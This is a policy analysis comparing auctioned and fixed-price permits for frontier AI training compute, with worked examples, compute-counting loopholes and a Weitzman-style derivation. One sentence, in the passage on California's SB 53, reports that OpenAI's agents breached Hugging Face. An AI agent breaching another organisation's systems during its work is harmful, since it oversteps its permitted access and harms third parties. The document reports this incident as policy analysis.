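# Fixed-Price and Auctioned Permits for Frontier AI Compute

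## What a compute permit is and the two ways to sell it

A compute permit gives a developer the right to carry out one large training run of an artificial intelligence (AI) system or to use a stated amount of computing power. A regulator issues the permits, and under a permit law it would be illegal to start such a run without one. A government might want permits to limit how many very powerful systems companies train each year, or to make companies pay for the risks they impose on others. It could auction a fixed number of permits, or set a price and sell as many as developers want to buy. The model comes from pollution control. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) recounts how the European Union has capped emissions and let companies trade permits since 2005. Other governments charge a set tax on each tonne.

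### Counting compute

In this report, "compute" means the amount of computation that a developer uses to train or run an AI system, though writers on AI also use the word for the hardware itself. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares this amount to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in operations per second, then corresponds to the car's speed. If 20,000 chips each sustain 5 × 10^14 operations per second, together they perform 10^19 per second and complete a run of 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Several laws and bills use 10^26 operations to mark out the largest models.

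Training takes this much arithmetic because it repeats a small correction an enormous number of times. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts each of the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the next prediction slightly better. For a standard model, the usual approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^26 FLOP.

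Developers pay for runs of this size because of scaling laws, which describe how a model predictably makes fewer mistakes on text it has not seen as compute, parameters and data increase together. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that the compute used for notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. The abilities that come with lower error are harder to predict. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and the skill appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how testers score the answers. Either way, a regulator who worries about unexpected and dangerous abilities has some reason to look hardest at the largest runs.

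*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, makes the standard case for regulating compute rather than data or algorithms. A frontier training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Chips are physical goods, so a government can keep them from a particular user, which it can hardly do with an algorithm. An inspector who knows the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran can work out how much compute a developer used. The supply chain also depends on a few companies, and at some stages only one, to design the chips and make the machines that produce them.

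Each of these points needs qualification. Companies in a country that cannot import chips can still rent time on chips elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts such rented access at roughly a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates, then after three years a developer can reach the same ability with a sixteenth of the compute, and a permit rule that has not been updated will miss it. Some capable systems also needed relatively little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. Heim and colleagues make two points about compute controls that also apply to permits. They conclude that such controls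 suit risks from a small number of very compute-intensive models, and they warn that central control over compute is itself open to abuse.

### Permits, caps and sales

A covered run is a training run large enough to need a permit. Setting that threshold is a separate and difficult decision. The cap is the largest number of permits that the regulator will issue in a period, such as a year. If the rules allow trading, a company may sell its permit to another, which doesn't change the total number of permits. For example, if a permit holder's project collapses in March, a developer without a permit can buy that one.

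In a uniform-price auction, each developer submits a bid, and the regulator awards permits to the highest bidders until it reaches the cap. All winners pay the same price. There are several ways to set that price; here it is the highest losing bid, so no winner pays its own bid.

In a fixed-price sale, the regulator announces a price and sells a permit to every developer that pays it, with no cap on the number sold. Companies have little reason to trade permits, since nobody would pay another company more than the regulator charges.

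Either way, the buyer gets only permission and still has to buy or rent the chips. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) advocates a different kind of market, in which companies would trade computing power itself, much as they have traded crude oil futures since 1983. The article also cites the radio spectrum auctions that began in the 1990s, which are a closer precedent for permits because winners bought the right to use certain frequencies and had to build their own transmitters.

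How much a developer will pay for a permit depends on its permit value, which is what it gains from a covered run after all its costs except the permit. A company that expects a run to bring in $2.4bn, and expects to spend $1.5bn on chips, power and staff, has a permit value of $900m. It profits from buying the permit and training only if the permit's price is below $900m.

### Six developers

In this invented example, six developers each want one covered run in the coming year. Their permit values are $900m for A, $700m for B, $500m for C, $350m for D, $200m for E and $80m for F. In an auction, each developer bids exactly its permit value. For now, nobody trains without a permit, though cheating would change the results considerably.

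Suppose the regulator auctions three permits. A, B and C bid the most and win. Each pays the highest losing bid, which is D's $350m, so the regulator collects $1,050m. A gains $550m, B $350m and C $150m. D would not have gained by bidding more, because to win it would have had to outbid C and pay $500m for a run worth $350m.

Suppose the regulator posts a price of $360m instead of holding an auction. A, B and C each value a run at more than that, so they buy. D values a run at $350m, so it does not. The same three companies do one run each, as in the auction, and pay $1,080m in total. At a posted price of $150m, D and E would also buy, for a total of five runs and $750m in revenue.

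A regulator who knows the six values can therefore reach the same number of runs by either method. For three runs, it can cap permits at three or set any price above $350m and up to $500m. For five, it can cap permits at five or set any price above $80m and up to $200m. More generally, call the values v1, v2, v3 and so on, in descending order. An auction of K permits produces K runs at a price equal to the (K+1)th value, and a posted price produces K runs if it is above the (K+1)th value and no higher than the Kth. On these assumptions, the choice of method affects how much the winners pay, within limits, but not the number of runs.

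Then every value doubles, perhaps because a new product has caught on and each developer expects twice the profit from its next model. The values are now $1,800m, $1,400m, $1,000m, $700m, $400m and $160m. The regulator set its cap or its price before the change and has not adjusted it.

| Method | Runs at the original values | Revenue | Runs after doubling | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction of three permits | 3 (A, B, C), at $350m each | $1,050m | 3 (A, B, C), at $700m each | $2,100m |
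| Posted price of $360m | 3 (A, B, C) | $1,080m | 5 (A to E) | $1,800m |
| Posted price of $150m | 5 (A to E) | $750m | 6 (A to F) | $900m |

In the auction, the extra demand raises the price but leaves the number of runs at three. D would now pay up to $700m, so the winners must pay that much to keep it out. At the posted price of $360m, D and E also find the permit worth buying, so five companies train. To get back to three, the regulator would have to realize that its price was too low and raise it above $700m.

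A rise much smaller than a doubling would have the same effect. The $360m price is only just above D's value, so if everyone's values rose by 3 per cent, D would buy a permit too. A price of $420m would have been safer, since it gives three runs until values rise by a fifth or fall by more than 16 per cent. But a regulator can only choose such a price if it knows roughly where the gap between C's and D's values lies. A fixed price can also turn out too high. If all six values halved, only A would train at $360m, while the auction would still sell three permits, at $175m each.

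How far values might move is uncertain, because developers keep them private and no permit sale has revealed them. Spending on chips gives a rough hint. Heffernan (2026), in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, an opinion piece against federal limits on AI, cites data-centre revenue of $89.0bn at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, for the quarter to 26 July 2026, up 117 per cent in a year. A chip company's revenue doesn't measure the profit on a training run, but permit values are unlikely to stay fixed in a market where purchases of the main input more than double in a year.

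If the regulator misjudges demand, a cap will therefore lead to an unexpected price, while a posted price will lead to an unexpected number of runs. Almost every question in designing compute permits, including how hard it will be to stop developers from training without one, depends on which of these errors the government can better tolerate.

### The law in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, no government appears to sell compute permits. The United States is the best-documented case, and Congress is considering many AI bills there. None of the bills described below would set up a permit sale, but several involve compute, limit training, or charge AI companies money, so they are easy to mistake for permit schemes.

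A duty to report lets a developer train as much as it likes if it tells someone. Most rules with a compute threshold work this way. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings duties such as evaluation and incident monitoring. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that it defines these so narrowly that the breach of the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger a report. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would add published risk plans and reviews by independent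 verifiers, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work in an emergency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill in November. The White House accord of 29 September is lighter still, since the six companies that promised audits and outside evaluations did so voluntarily, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

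A licence goes further, since the holder may not act without it. It resembles a permit in that respect but differs in how the government decides who gets one. An official grants a licence to every applicant that meets certain standards, so if ten meet them, ten get licences. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed something close to this for models above 10^26 operations, which developers could not release without going through federal testing (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Representative Pramila Jayapal would require every AI company to hold a public charter, renewable every ten years. Her plan's charter fees would fund the new authority and would not ration anything. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that she has yet to introduce the plan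 as a bill.

The closest existing equivalent to a compute permit is a US export licence. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed one to provide chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than a small cluster's worth of compute, which ChinaTalk equates to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. As with a compute permit, the government measures an amount of compute and forbids its use above a threshold without permission. But officials will judge applications case by case, without stated criteria, and the government neither caps the total amount of compute nor sells the licences.

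Other proposals limit the quantity of training without selling any of it. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar describe their bill, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Heffernan gives the threshold as 10^25 operations. The pause is equivalent to a permit cap of zero. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government require each company to spend, for example, 70 per cent of its compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that it publishes, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable. Because the limit is on shares, a company that doubles its stock of chips doubles its allowance. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would start with audited reports of how companies use their compute.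 A permit regulator would also need this kind of measurement.

Taxes are the hardest to tell apart from permits, because a fixed-price sale without a cap resembles a tax on each training run. The legal difference is that a developer must hold a permit before the run begins, whereas a taxpayer may train first and pay later. The taxes now under discussion also fall on things other than training runs. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists charges on chip exports, on data centres' electricity and on tokens, and *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that some progressives are promoting the electricity and token taxes. *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (Mayer Brown, 2026) describes several plans to tax data centres, including Senator Ruben Gallego's proposed 10 per cent tax on their gross revenue. A developer that trained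 a very large model without releasing it would owe no token tax, but in the six-developer example it would still need a permit.

Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* describes how India does the opposite, using public tenders to buy computing time and providing it to start-ups and researchers at subsidised rates. Government auctions of the right to train appear in published proposals such as Christoph's, not in statutes.

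## Deciding what a permit covers

In the six-developer example, each company wants one training run and a permit covers one run. A real law would have to specify what the regulator counts, which could be training runs above a certain size, the FLOP developers use in training, the FLOP they use to serve customers, or chips and data-centre capacity. The choice depends on which harm the government wants to limit. Dangerous abilities arise mainly in training, but serving customers uses much of the electricity, and a government that fears rapid automation may care most about the number of chips.

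### Training runs

A permit for each run is the easiest to administer. The regulator needs to know only whether a run exceeds the threshold, say 10^26 FLOP, and whether the developer holds a permit. However, a cap of three permits limits the number of large runs but not their size. A run of 10^28 FLOP needs the same permit as a run of 10^26, so once a developer has paid for one, the permit gives it no reason to use less compute.

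Near the threshold, developers have a strong reason to split their work. Suppose a company wants to use 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. It can train a model with half of that, save it, and start a second run from the saved copy with the other half. Neither run needs a permit, and the company ends up with much the same model. Christoph lists this kind of splitting among the unsolved problems of his proposal. Adding up all the compute that went into a model, across every run, would be the obvious remedy, but someone would have to decide which compute counts.

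Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count everything the developer spent on the project. A narrower count can leave out the models used to write or clean training data, the versions that were trained and then discarded, and the "teacher" model in distillation, where the final model learns from another model's answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6m for its V3 model, but as Casper and colleagues point out, that figure left out the cost of the teacher, R1. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, has recommended leaving discarded versions out of the count, but Casper and colleagues consider this a loophole.

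Under a permit law, a teacher model above the threshold would need its own permit. A project made up of smaller pieces is a harder case. If the teacher takes 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP, the machine-written data 0.5 × 10^26 and the final run 0.7 × 10^26, no piece reaches the threshold, though the project as a whole uses twice the threshold.

Companies could also split the work, with one publishing a half-trained model and another downloading it and finishing the training. Casper and colleagues would generally not count the compute behind models and data that anyone can get for free, because it's often impossible to find out how much was used. They suggest still counting it for anything the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months, and they treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. Two companies with only an informal understanding could still use this loophole.

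They would also exempt work that only reduces risk, such as removing images of child abuse from the training data, so that counting its compute doesn't discourage developers from doing it. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors could check. A separate threshold for cost would help where compute is hard to count. For example, a company that buys answers from another company's model may not know how many FLOP they took, but it knows what it paid. Some cases will remain unclear under any rules, such as basic research that later contributes to five different models.

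### Training compute, weighted by risk

If the regulator instead issues permits in units of 10^26 FLOP, a larger run needs more of them. The company above needs 1.8 units whether it trains in one run or two halves. Splitting reduces the number of permits needed only if the pieces are small enough to qualify for an exemption, which the law would need anyway to avoid making every university buy permits.

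The regulator then has to measure how much compute a run used, not just whether it passed a threshold. Christoph notes that cloud companies already track use by the GPU-hour, which is one hour on one chip (a graphics processing unit). Converting those hours into FLOP requires knowing what share of their maximum speed the chips ran at. If a developer reports 40 per cent when the true figure was 50 per cent, it hides a fifth of its compute. At $100m per unit, that saves $20m on a run of 10^26 FLOP.

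Christoph's proposal uses compute units of this kind. A regulator decides which runs are high-stakes and caps the total compute for them in each period, and developers can trade permits. How many permits a developer needs also depends on risk:

permits needed = compute in units × risk multiplier

Independent evaluators assess the developer, and better safeguards and a lower danger of misuse reduce its multiplier. Christoph doesn't suggest values, but at $100m per unit, for example, a developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would pay $50m for a one-unit run, and a developer with a multiplier of 2 would pay $200m. The second developer would therefore be willing to spend up to $150m on safeguards that cut its multiplier to 0.5.

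It would also save $150m by convincing the evaluators that its safeguards were better than they are, so it matters who appoints and pays the evaluators. Another difficulty is that a developer needs the permit before it trains, when there is no model to test. Evaluators could judge the company's security and its earlier models, but they might be wrong about the new one. One solution would be to charge every developer at a multiplier of 2 and refund the difference after tests on the finished model. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) mentions a similar deposit, which a developer would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set time.

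Risk weights also make the cap a limit on estimated risk rather than on compute. With three units on sale, developers with a multiplier of 0.5 could use six units of compute, while developers with a multiplier of 2 could use only one and a half. The total risk is about the same in both cases if the evaluators are right, but if they set the multipliers too low, developers could create more risk than the government intended to allow.

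In the six-developer example, suppose each run takes one unit and the multiplier is 2 for A, 0.5 for D and 1 for everyone else. At a posted price of $360m per unit, A owes $720m and still trains, because its run is worth $900m. B and C train as before. D, which could not afford the permit earlier, now owes only $180m for a run worth $350m, so it trains too, making four runs instead of three. At $460m per unit, A would owe $920m and drop out, leaving B, C and D.

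Christoph compares his multiplier to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets, and he accepts that those rules also have problems with gaming and measurement. I would add that bank regulators have decades of data on losses from different kinds of loans, while evaluators of frontier models have no comparable record. The first multipliers would therefore be largely guesswork, and a narrow range such as 0.8 to 1.25 would limit the damage from bad guesses.

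### Compute used to serve customers

Running a trained model to answer a question is called inference. It takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 500 billion parameters uses about 7.5 × 10^14 FLOP on a question and answer of 750 tokens. Bornstein and Bedi cite 2.5 billion prompts a day for OpenAI. At that rate, a year of answers with this model would take about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than many frontier training runs.

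To check such a figure, a regulator would need to know the size of each model, which companies often keep secret. *Token Taxes*, by Irwin, Wu and Barez, proposes a charge on usage at the point of sale, which would apply where customers use a model and not where its servers are. That is easier to audit, but a token from a small model takes much less compute than one from a large model, and a company that uses its own model for research sells no tokens. The boundary between using a model and training it is also blurred. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the training program adjusts it according to how good they are. If only training or only use requires permits, developers will try to classify this work as whichever is exempt.

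Bornstein and Bedi would cover inference only. They want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies, and they fear that a cap on all AI development would harm research. Their regulator gives the allowances away, because they expect companies to move abroad if they have to pay. Companies can sell spare allowances or save them for later years. Each company i receives

A_i = O_i × B × C_i

where A_i is its allowances, O_i is the number of FLOP it performs, B is a benchmark for the energy that a FLOP should take, and C_i is an "assistance factor". The factor can simply be 1, or the regulator can raise it for clean energy and lower it for past violations. If the company actually uses E_i of energy per FLOP, its allowances cover F_i = A_i/E_i FLOP. For example, a company that performs 10^27 FLOP with a factor of 1 and uses 20 per cent less energy than the benchmark has enough for 1.25 × 10^27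 and can sell the surplus. A company that uses 25 per cent more energy has enough for only 0.8 × 10^27 and must buy allowances or cut back.

They then prove that companies use fewer FLOP under trading than without it. In their model, a company chooses a number of FLOP, x. Its models' errors shrink in proportion to 1/x^k, where k is a positive number, and each FLOP costs a. The company therefore maximises −x^(−k) − ax. The best choice is the point where one more FLOP reduces errors by exactly as much as it costs:

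x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Now let allowances trade at a price b per FLOP. A company that uses one more FLOP has to buy an allowance or give up selling one, so the FLOP really costs a + b:

x* = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

This is smaller whenever b is above zero. With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, the company's use falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

The proof assumes that companies are rational, that the cost of a FLOP is constant, that nobody cheats and that allowances have a positive price. It covers a single year with no saving of allowances. It also treats F_i as fixed, which I think is a serious gap, because under the allocation formula a company that performs more FLOP receives more allowances. If each FLOP brings r new allowances, measured in FLOP, where r = B × C_i/E_i, then the net cost of one more FLOP is a + b(1 − r). If r = 1, the company uses 10 units, as it would with no scheme. If r = 1.5,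 because the company is very energy-efficient, it uses about 14. Basing allowances on an average of past years, as the EU does, would delay and weaken this effect but not remove it.

The scheme would therefore give companies a good reason to use less energy per FLOP, but it might not reduce the number of FLOP. It also doesn't limit the total number of allowances, since the supply grows with the industry. A government that wanted a firm limit would have to set the total first and scale every company's share to fit. Since training needs no allowances, the scheme would not directly address the risks of the largest training runs.

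### Chips and data-centre capacity

A regulator can count chips before anyone has used them. The United States tried this with exports. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) describes a rule that set a middle tier of countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. Each could import a fixed amount of chip performance, equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, between 2025 and 2027. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

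At 5 × 10^14 operations per second each, 50,000 chips perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Their owner could do eight training runs of 10^26 FLOP, one very large run, or no training at all. A limit on chips restricts a developer's total computation, but the regulator still doesn't know what the chips are used for.

Companies get round chip limits by modifying the chip or hiding the buyer. Nvidia's H20, a less powerful model, did not count towards the import limit. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* reports that Nvidia sold Chinese companies the H800, a slightly modified H100, for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it. DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models largely on H800s and H20s. Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million silicon dies for advanced chips. Even a simple count of chips can depend on trusting the seller. According to IAPS's *New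 BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a US policy of January 2026 let exporters sell H200 chips to China if they certified that they were selling less than half as many there as in the United States.

The most ambitious proposal for capacity permits is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. Its six authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In their "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays AI far smarter than humans until 2040. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, quotes the part on permits, in which participating countries let their production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and compute equal to 5 billion H100s, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The quoted passage gives no price for compute.

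According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction the permits. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* reports that most of the money goes to American adults as a dividend, starting at $45,000 each in 2032. These numbers are roughly consistent. If all 80 million robots needed a new permit that year, the permits would bring in $16tn, and the dividend for about 270 million adults would cost $12tn.

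Accounts of the growth limit differ. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, describe a limit of one doubling a year, while the passage in the review allows two. After three years, the first limit permits 8 times the original amount and the second 64 times. Two doublings a year is also no slower than today's growth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute devoted to frontier models doubles every six months. The cap restricts growth in the scenario only because robots and AI would otherwise multiply even faster.

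Permits to build suit a government that wants to slow automation and share its profits. Growiec and colleagues expect that if machines could do all essential work, most income would go to the owners of chips and robots. Their survey of ways to redistribute that income includes permits for both. But such permits do almost nothing by themselves to limit dangerous training. Five billion H100s working together could in principle finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 40 seconds. Plan A therefore has separate rules for training. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, data centres that train AI would publish the size of their runs and let others verify that they were running the code they claimed.

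The review's author expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has. The two countries would also argue about what counts as a robot. Compute is easier to define, but they would still have to agree on how to divide it.

### Better algorithms

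Every limit on FLOP or chips loosens as algorithms improve. If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, a run of C FLOP after t years can do what would have taken C × g^t FLOP at the start. For example, if efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^27 FLOP after two years can do what would have taken 9 × 10^27 FLOP at the start.

Estimates of g vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The doubling every nine months in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* is equivalent to about 2.5-fold growth a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of a token falls about fortyfold a year while the price of a FLOP on a chip falls by 30 per cent, so cheaper chips leave a 28-fold improvement unexplained. But token prices also fall when companies accept lower profits or when a small model learns from a large one, so the 28-fold figure is weak evidence of how much compute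 a new frontier model needs. For training, I would plan around the 2.5-fold rate, though without much confidence in it. Small differences in the rate compound, so over five years doubling every nine months multiplies efficiency by about 100, while tripling every year multiplies it by 243.

Suppose a developer loses the auction for a permit to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, where permits are required above a threshold of 10^26. If training efficiency triples each year, then in less than eight months the developer will be able to train an equally good model below the threshold, without a permit, so losing the auction only delays the developer.

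Permits may also speed up efficiency gains, because developers work harder to save FLOP when each one costs more. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American chip controls had this effect on DeepSeek, which found ways to match leading models with much less compute. They welcome the effect because they want efficiency, but it's a drawback for a government trying to hold back dangerous abilities. Plan A has a related weakness. It would make all AI research public, which would give companies less reason to race for secret improvements but would also let anyone training in violation of the deal use the published ones.

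Casper and colleagues recommend updating thresholds regularly, for example every three or six months. To keep up with a yearly tripling, the regulator would have to cut its threshold by 24 per cent each quarter. After three years, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have fallen to 3.7 × 10^24. A run at the threshold, which once needed 20,000 chips for 116 days, would need about 740 of the same chips for the same time. If the price of a FLOP also fell by 30 per cent a year, the cost of a run at the threshold would drop from $100m to about $1.3m. Many universities and small companies could afford such a run, and it would be much easier to hide.

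A government that wants to deal with only a few very large developers would have to raise its threshold as the biggest runs grow. Anyone could then train, without a permit, a model as capable as those the government used to restrict.

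## Choosing between a fixed number of permits and a fixed price

Whatever unit a permit covers, the regulator has to set a number or a price before it knows how much developers will want to train. When permit values doubled in the six-developer example, the $360m posted price allowed D and E to train as well, while the auction still allowed only three runs. The two extra runs were worth $1,100m to the companies. If each run does $360m of expected harm to everyone else, the fixed price did better than the cap, because the extra runs were worth more than the $720m of harm they would do. The cap did better if the fourth run alone would do $1,200m of harm, since that is more than both extra runs were worth.

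Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) turned this comparison into a formula. Most Western economists favoured prices, and he thought they had little reason to. A planner that knows everything can get any quantity it wants by setting the right price, and finding that price takes the same information as finding the right quantity. Any advantage of one over the other must therefore come from what the planner doesn't know.

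### Deriving the formula

Weitzman wrote about a desirable good, such as clean air, that costs something to produce. Training is the reverse, since developers gain from it and other people bear the harm. His cost curve therefore becomes the developers' benefit curve, and his benefit curve becomes the harm curve. *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* (Karp and Traeger, 2018) uses this version of the model for pollution.

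Let q be the total training compute developers use in a year, in units of 10^26 FLOP. Marginal benefit (MB) is what developers gain from one more unit, and marginal harm (MH) is the expected damage it does to everyone else. Developers do their most profitable training first, so marginal benefit falls by c with each further unit. Marginal harm rises by b with each unit. The regulator's best estimate is that the two curves cross at q₀ units, where both equal p. The regulator can auction permits for q₀ units or sell any number of permits at p per unit. Because both curves are straight lines, these are the best cap and the best price it can choose.

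The regulator's estimate of marginal benefit is wrong by some amount θ, which the developers know. On average θ is zero, and the average of its square, the variance, is σ². So:

MB = p + θ − c(q − q₀)

MH = p + b(q − q₀)

Under the cap, developers use q₀ units whatever θ turns out to be. At the fixed price, they keep buying until one more unit is worth only p to them. Setting MB equal to p gives

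q − q₀ = θ/c

Call this extra compute x. At the start, a little more training brings developers p + θ and does harm of p, for a net gain of θ per unit. The net gain then shrinks by b + c with each further unit. Adding it up over all x units gives

θx − (b + c)x²/2

Replacing x with θ/c gives

θ²/c − (b + c)θ²/(2c²) = θ²(c − b)/(2c²)

This is how much better the fixed price does than the cap for one particular error. Averaging over all possible errors turns θ² into σ²:

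expected advantage of the fixed price = σ²(c − b)/(2c²)

If θ is negative, developers buy fewer than q₀ units at the fixed price, and the same expression measures society's gain or loss from the reduction.

The price is better than the cap if c is greater than b, meaning that marginal benefit falls faster than marginal harm rises. The best response to the error would be θ/(b + c) extra units, the point where the true curves cross. The cap allows no response, while the price allows a response of θ/c. That is too large whenever b is positive, because developers pay the same price for every unit and so don't account for the rising harm from each additional one. The excess is slight when b is small, but when b is large the best response is close to zero, so the cap comes nearer to it.

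The gain from choosing the better method is proportional to the variance σ². A regulator with no uncertainty could use either method, while doubling the typical error quadruples the gain. The 2c² in the denominator reflects how strongly developers respond to a wrong price. If benefit falls steeply, they train almost the same amount whatever the price, so the choice hardly matters. If the benefit curve is nearly flat, a small mistake in the price leads to far too many runs or far too few.

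Uncertainty about harm does not appear in the formula because it makes both methods worse by the same amount, as long as it is unrelated to the developers' benefit.

### Two worked cases

Suppose q₀ is 10 units and p is $500m, or 50 if money is counted in tens of millions of dollars. Let c = 2 and σ² = 16. Each further unit is then worth $20m less to developers than the one before, and the regulator's typical error is σ = 4, or $40m. The table shows what happens if marginal benefit turns out to be $40m higher than expected. "Loss" is the shortfall from the best possible outcome.

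| | Harm rises slowly (b = 1) | Harm rises fast (b = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount of extra compute | 1.33 units | 0.5 units |
| Extra compute under the cap | 0 | 0 |
| Extra compute at the fixed price | 2 units | 2 units |
| Loss under the cap | 2.67 | 1 |
| Loss at the fixed price | 0.67 | 9 |
| Better method | Price, by 2 | Cap, by 8 |

The formula gives the same answers: 16 × (2 − 1)/8 = 2 and 16 × (2 − 6)/8 = −8. In dollars, the price is better by $20m in the first case, and the cap is better by $80m in the second. Doubling the typical error from $40m to $80m would quadruple these figures to $80m and $320m.

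Wrongly choosing a price can be much worse than wrongly choosing a cap. Weitzman observed that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can. For any given b above zero, the price can outperform the cap by at most σ²/(8b), which happens when c is twice b. The first case already reaches this maximum for b = 1. There is no limit on how much worse than the cap the price can be. If b stays at 1 and the benefit curve flattens to c = 0.5, the cap is better by 16.

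A fixed price also becomes less attractive if the regulator doesn't know how strongly developers will respond to it. Weitzman's formula for this situation multiplies the harm term by 1 + δ², where δ is the typical error in the estimated response, as a share of that response. In the first case, an error of 50 per cent reduces the price's advantage from 2 to 1.5, and an error of 100 per cent removes it. Without any past sales, a regulator could easily make an error of that size.

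### Auctions and assigned quotas

A fixed price and an auction both leave training to the companies that value it most. Economists often favour prices for this reason. It is a good reason to prefer a price to a quota that the government assigns to each company, but not to prefer it to an auction.

Weitzman's version of the model for many producers shows how much the sorting is worth. Suppose that, in the second case, where harm rises fast, six similar developers each have an independent error with a variance of 16. The fixed price then beats equal, non-tradable quotas by 2, even though it controls the total less well. If officials auction the same total, the auction beats the fixed price by 1.33. This margin is below 8 partly because six independent errors partly cancel out. In reality, one new product or algorithm is likely to raise demand at several companies at once, which would bring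 the margin back towards 8.

### Does harm from frontier AI jump or accumulate?

In the six-developer example, permit values fall by an average of $164m from one developer to the next. Using this as a rough value for c, a cap is better if each further run causes at least $164m more expected harm than the one before it. Nobody has measured this increase in harm for real training runs, and people who disagree about caps often disagree about the shape of the harm curve.

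The best argument for a cap is that some abilities are dangerous only once they pass a certain level. Weitzman's own examples of sharply curved benefits include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of attack that just overcomes a given defence. The second example fits AI well. A model that finds software flaws more slowly than defenders repair them may do little damage, while a slightly better one could do a great deal. One or two training runs too many could then do great harm, and a regulator that sells to every buyer cannot rule them out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses this reasoning to propose a hard limit of 10^24 FLOP on training, about a third of the 3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek used for V3. The limit rests on the expectation that models below that level are safe with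 current algorithms, and it leaves a margin for better ones.

In *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (2018), Weitzman explains why economists who study carbon dioxide have strongly favoured taxes. Emissions over five or ten years are a tiny fraction of the carbon dioxide already in the air, so the harm from one more tonne barely changes over that period. A new AI system, however, may be well beyond any earlier one, in which case the assumption of nearly constant harm from each additional unit doesn't apply.

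One of two good replies is that many risks may simply add up. Suppose every large run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that does $5tn of damage. Then each run does $500m of expected harm, however many others take place that year. This is the case where b = 0, and in the worked example the fixed price is then better by 4. A regulator could charge $500m per run and let developers decide which runs are worth it.

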